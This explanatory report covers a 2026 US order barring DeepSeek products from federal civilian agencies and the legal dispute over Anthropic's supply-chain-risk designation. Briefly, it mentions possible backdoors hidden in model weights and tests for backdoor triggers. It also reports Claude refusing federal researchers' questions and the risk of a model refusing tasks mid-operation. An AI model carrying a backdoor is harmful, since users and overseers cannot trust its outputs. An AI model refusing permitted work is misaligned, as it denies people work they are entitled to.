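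An agency can ask for an exception, more time or a waiver of particular requirements. It has to name the product, explain why it needs the exception (for a mission-critical function, for example) and describe how it would reduce the risk. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, decides whether to grant the request. According to ExecutiveGov, requests were due within 60 days of the order, which would have been 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. CyberScoop instead describes the limit as 60 days' advance notice. Because the request comes from the agency, a contractor that wants an exception has to persuade its client to ask for one.

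Until agencies finish removing the products, DHS encourages them to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep fuller logs, add controls against data theft, and flag unusual activity. These measures could reveal a forgotten DeepSeek app that is still sending data, but would not reveal DeepSeek's weights running on an internal server without sending data outside the network.

### Reporting within three business days

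*DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley on The Legal 500, explains what the order requires when a civilian agency's contract contains the clause FAR 52.204-30 or its newer counterpart, 52.240-91. The contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it supplied any DeepSeek product to the government or used one in performing the contract. The inquiry includes third-party products created using DeepSeek and anything subcontractors provided. A contractor that finds such a product must report it within three business days, and it can't supply or use DeepSeek products on civilian contracts in future.

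The word "used" matters here because the contractor delivers summaries, not models. If a barred model wrote one of those summaries, the contractor used it in performing the contract. The contractor therefore has to ask about:

- the model on its server, and the models it came from
- the 4-bit copies on staff laptops
- every host to which the gateway has sent its requests since July
- other tools that staff use on the contract, such as translation software and code editors
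- its subcontractors' answers to the same questions

A product's name isn't enough to identify the models it contains. Cursor, for example, used Kimi in its own coding model. The obvious next step is to check the supplier's AI bill of materials (AI-BOM).

The three business days start when the contractor discovers the product. If it identifies a DeepSeek product on Friday 13 November, its report is due on Wednesday 18 November. That is enough time to write a report but probably not to find out what is on 200 laptops, so the contractor needs to keep an up-to-date list of its models.

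FAR 52.204-30 defines a reasonable inquiry as a search for information the contractor already has, and it doesn't require an audit. The contractor therefore shouldn't have to compare the weights of every model it uses with DeepSeek's. But if it has already made the comparison, the result is information it already has. A high similarity score doesn't prove that a model was derived from DeepSeek's, and Wiley doesn't discuss how sure a contractor has to be before the three-day reporting period begins. The cautious course is to question the supplier the same day and, without a convincing answer, to report the match as unconfirmed.

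### What "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could mean

Published accounts of the order don't define this phrase, and they paraphrase it differently. The Legal 500 refers to products "created using DeepSeek", which could include ordinary software if a programmer used DeepSeek to write part of it. IBTimes UK describes tools "built on" the company's models, which suggests that the model is part of the product. Neither account applies the phrase to particular kinds of model. The readings below therefore rest on the quoted wording and DHS's stated reasons, and the contractor would need its client's written answer before relying on them.

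| What the contractor might be using | Does the wording cover it? | Best evidence of whether the contractor is using it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own API | Yes | A record of which host answered each request |
| DeepSeek's weights on an American host | Almost certainly | Hardware attestation that includes the root hash of the weights; failing that, a statistical audit |
| A quantised copy of those weights | Almost certainly | A conversion manifest and re-derivation; failing that, a comparison of weights |
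| Another company's fine-tune of them | Very probably | The training record, checked by comparing weights |
| A model trained on DeepSeek's outputs | Unclear | The developer's record of its training data |

DeepSeek indisputably provides its own API, but the gateway may have used that API without the contractor's knowledge. The contractor therefore needs the gateway's records of where it sent each request, preferably signed, and a contract that limits which hosts the gateway can use.

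The order applies to products that DeepSeek developed, and its wording doesn't depend on who runs them, so it appears to cover weights on an American host. The best argument against coverage is that no data goes to China. However, Crowell & Moring says the order identifies DeepSeek's free open-source models themselves as presenting "multiple threat vectors", which makes it very hard to argue that DHS meant only the app and the API. NowSecure's suggestion of an American host was reasonable privacy advice in 2025, but it wouldn't help a federal contractor now.

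A quantised copy has a new hash and often a new publisher. The removal requirement would still apply if the copy counted as a third party's product, because it is made from DeepSeek's weights. The contractor can't find 4-bit copies on its laptops by searching for DeepSeek's published hashes, but Cisco's kit should identify them.

Another company's fine-tune of a DeepSeek model is the clearest example of a third-party product developed using DeepSeek. Comparing weights should usually reveal it, but can also suggest the wrong developer. DeepSeek has released smaller models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1 model. Their weights would resemble Qwen's or Llama's, although DeepSeek made them and the order plainly covers them. The contractor should therefore also check who published each model.

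Brief-70B shows how hard the last case is. If Lantern, the model that wrote Brief's training summaries, had been DeepSeek's, a broad reading of the order would cover Brief, because the lab would have used a running copy of DeepSeek to develop it. A narrow reading would not, because an "implementation" would have to be inside the product, and Brief contains none of DeepSeek's weights. Most of DHS's reasons favour the narrow reading, because a contractor that runs Brief on its own server sends nothing to China. The concern about biased content favours the broad one, since a model may learn biases from the text it imitates.

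Another federal document makes the narrow reading harder to rely on. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of copying American models through industrial-scale distillation. Agencies that think distillation takes something valuable from a model can't easily maintain that a model distilled from DeepSeek contains nothing of DeepSeek. But the broad reading has no obvious limit. The web now contains text written by DeepSeek's chatbot, so a developer that trains on web pages can't certify that its training data includes none of that text.

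The contractor should treat the first four cases as barred and ask its client about the fifth. Its question should describe how the model was made, because definitions of descent differ. Cisco's definition, for example, excludes training on another model's outputs.

### Why an isolated copy is still barred

Suppose the contractor runs DeepSeek's weights on a server with no network connection, has read all the code in the model's folder, and has logs showing that nothing has left the machine. This addresses most of DHS's reasons, because the contractor uses no account or app, sends no prompts to China, and stores no data there that the Chinese government could demand.

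The order still applies, because DHS's reasons for issuing it aren't conditions that a user can meet to escape it. The order covers a product because of who developed it, and no test of the network can change that. Two of the reasons also still apply when the system is isolated. The weights may contain a backdoor that no available test can rule out, and a summary may be biased even if nobody outside the building sees the document.

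There are practical arguments for a ban by origin. A purchasing officer can check a supplier's name but can't review every contractor's firewall, and somebody may later reconnect an isolated server. But the ban also excludes uses that pose little risk, and it doesn't cover similar models from other Chinese companies. It seems easier to defend for the app and API, where outsiders can't see what happens to the data, than for weights that an agency can isolate and test.

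Evidence about data flow can still help. The client could include it in a request for an exception, which has to describe other ways of reducing the risk. If the contractor discovers that it used a barred model in the past, the evidence would also help the client judge whether any documents reached China.

Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). A contractor could therefore keep using the model for commercial clients, provided it can show that nobody used the model on its federal contract. Using separate machines for federal work would make this much easier to show than a rule telling staff which model to choose.

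### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Department of War has used a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the department over these terms.

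In autumn 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree, and threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk or to compel it to provide its services as essential to national security.

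Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, FASCSA and an older defence statute, section 3252.

The department's case began with the principle that the government, not a supplier, decides how to use its weapons and software. In a four-page memo on the technical risks, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the department would depend on a "black box" from a hostile supplier. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use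 in a military operation, and that the company had proposed that the department call it for permission whenever it needed an exception to the restrictions.

Anthropic answered the technical part with evidence that the government didn't rebut. The company can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and it can't see the department's prompts. The deployed weights don't change. Anthropic has to train a new model to update Claude, and cloud providers and the department test that model before approving it. Anthropic also argued that the designation was punishment for speaking publicly about AI safety.

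### Two laws and two results

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with interference with military purchasing during a war, as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They didn't decide whether the designation was lawful, but they expedited the case.

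In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and gone beyond what section 3252 allows. By then, the government had stopped relying on its claim of secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". The email is strong evidence against the department's claim that it believed Anthropic might sabotage its systems.

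On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The two courts could reach different results partly because the laws define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
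| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld, 25 September |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation remains in force |

The majority held that FASCSA doesn't require malice. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't access or change the model afterwards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied on two incidents. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at a federal agency, and Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA required malicious intent, as section 3252 does.

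Some details weaken the evidence of refusals. According to Lin, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked promptly to resolve the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to the military operation. But the majority asked only whether the department's concern was reasonable, and a model that sometimes refuses work is a real problem for an army that depends on it.

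The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. Both courts considered the same events, so differences between the two laws can't explain this disagreement.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,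 predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because the court had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few for a reliable forecast, but the split between the two courts makes a rehearing more likely than usual.

The FASCSA designation therefore remained in force on 20 November. The California injunction was still in place, with no further developments in that case, when The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) described the position after the September ruling.

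The department hasn't softened its position. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks" (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two Lin described, and her account is better supported because it comes from the emails and declarations before the court.

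### What pinned, attested weights could settle

Pinning a model means identifying the approved version by its hash and allowing a machine to load only that version. If the department had pinned Claude's weights and run them on its own machines, with hardware attestation showing which weights were loaded, it would have met some of its concerns.

| The department's concern | Would pinned, attested weights meet it? |
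|---|---|
| Anthropic could change or disable a deployed model | Yes, if the department also controls any decryption key |
| The model could drift as Anthropic adds data | Yes |
| An update could introduce a fault or a hidden restriction | Partly |
| The black box could contain biases or a backdoor | No |
| The model could refuse a task during an operation | Partly |
| Anthropic's terms prohibit some uses | No |

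The first two concerns are about changes after deployment, which a hash check can detect. But the condition about the key matters because Anthropic might insist on keeping Claude's weights encrypted and running the key broker itself. It could then refuse the key when a machine next restarted, giving it the off switch the department feared. To prevent this, the department would have to run the broker itself or hold a copy of the key.

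Pinning also lets the department choose when to accept an update. The D.C. Circuit thought it significant that Anthropic could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). With pinned weights, no update could take effect until the department approved a new hash. The department could keep using the old version while testing the new one, though it would eventually have to update or fall behind.

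Pinning makes tests for refusals more useful, though it can't prevent refusals. As with the tests for backdoor triggers, about 3,000 realistic tasks without a refusal would give the department 95% confidence that the model refuses fewer than one such task in 1,000. The result would hold as long as the weights, instructions and settings stayed the same. It wouldn't apply to an operation unlike anything in the tests, where a refusal might matter most.

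Attestation identifies a model's weights but doesn't explain how they work, so the model remains a black box. The government conceded that this is equally true of Claude's competitors. A department that rejected every model it couldn't fully inspect would have no large model to use.

Better attestation probably wouldn't have changed the result in the D.C. Circuit. The government had already abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, and it still won on training, refusals and contract terms. Even perfect proof of which file was running wouldn't have resolved the department's concerns about what the company built and what it would agree to.

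### What the designation requires of contractors

Suppose our contractor also has a military client, and some of the contractor's staff use Claude. Its duties are less clear for Claude than for DeepSeek. Mondaq advises that a contractor doesn't have to remove Anthropic's products or certify anything until a department contracting officer tells it to in writing. The National Law Review recommends already treating the order as an active requirement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that some contracts may require companies to identify and report their use of Claude, and to stop using it if the department directs them to.

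The contractor can act on both positions by listing every use of Claude now, reading its contracts for the relevant clauses, and waiting for a written direction before removing anything. Earlier in 2026, the department asked some contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products, so a list would save time if this contractor got the same request.

The list should separate work on the military contract from everything else. Hegseth's original announcement would have barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, but Lin found that section 3252 did not give Hegseth that power. The FASCSA designation concerns work under the department's contracts. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, whether it extends to office tasks that only support that work, such as payroll or recruitment, depends on the case.

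Certifying the absence of Claude is harder than certifying the absence of an open-weight model. The contractor has no Claude weights to compare with a product's model, and a subcontractor's product may send requests to Claude without disclosing it. An audit of the product's answers could miss occasional use. Because the contractor can't know that nobody used Claude anywhere, it should certify only what it did and found, for example that it asked every supplier, checked its network records and found no use of Claude.

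The February announcement also showed how quickly users can lose access to a hosted model. Several agencies began cutting off Claude the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately. A contractor that relies on one company's API should have a second model already tested and approved. An open-weight model on the contractor's own server offers some protection because the provider can't shut it off, but the DeepSeek orders show that a government can still forbid its use.

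### Data terms and restrictions abroad

Evidence about data flow does count toward some government requirements. ExecutiveGov reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, has added contract terms requiring contractors and subcontractors to protect government data processed by large language models. Such a duty concerns what happens to the documents, regardless of who made the model. A contractor could show compliance with its records of outgoing traffic, its list of subcontractors, and the promises it obtained from the gateway and host about storage and training. Removing DeepSeek wouldn't satisfy the duty if the contractor's approved model sent client documents to an unapproved logging service.

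Restrictions on government use of DeepSeek began well before the 2026 orders. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency started blocking it on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states also barred it from government devices. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February 2025.

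Blocking access to a service restricts less than the American civilian order does. It stops staff from reaching DeepSeek's app and website, but doesn't by itself stop a ministry from running a downloaded copy of the weights or buying another company's product built on them. A ministry needs a network rule to comply, while an American agency also needs to know the origin of the models in the products it buys.

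South Korea's privacy regulator objected to particular practices, and DeepSeek could resume downloads after changing them. Under the American order, the company would have to persuade DHS to change its decision, which the department will review within a year and then annually.
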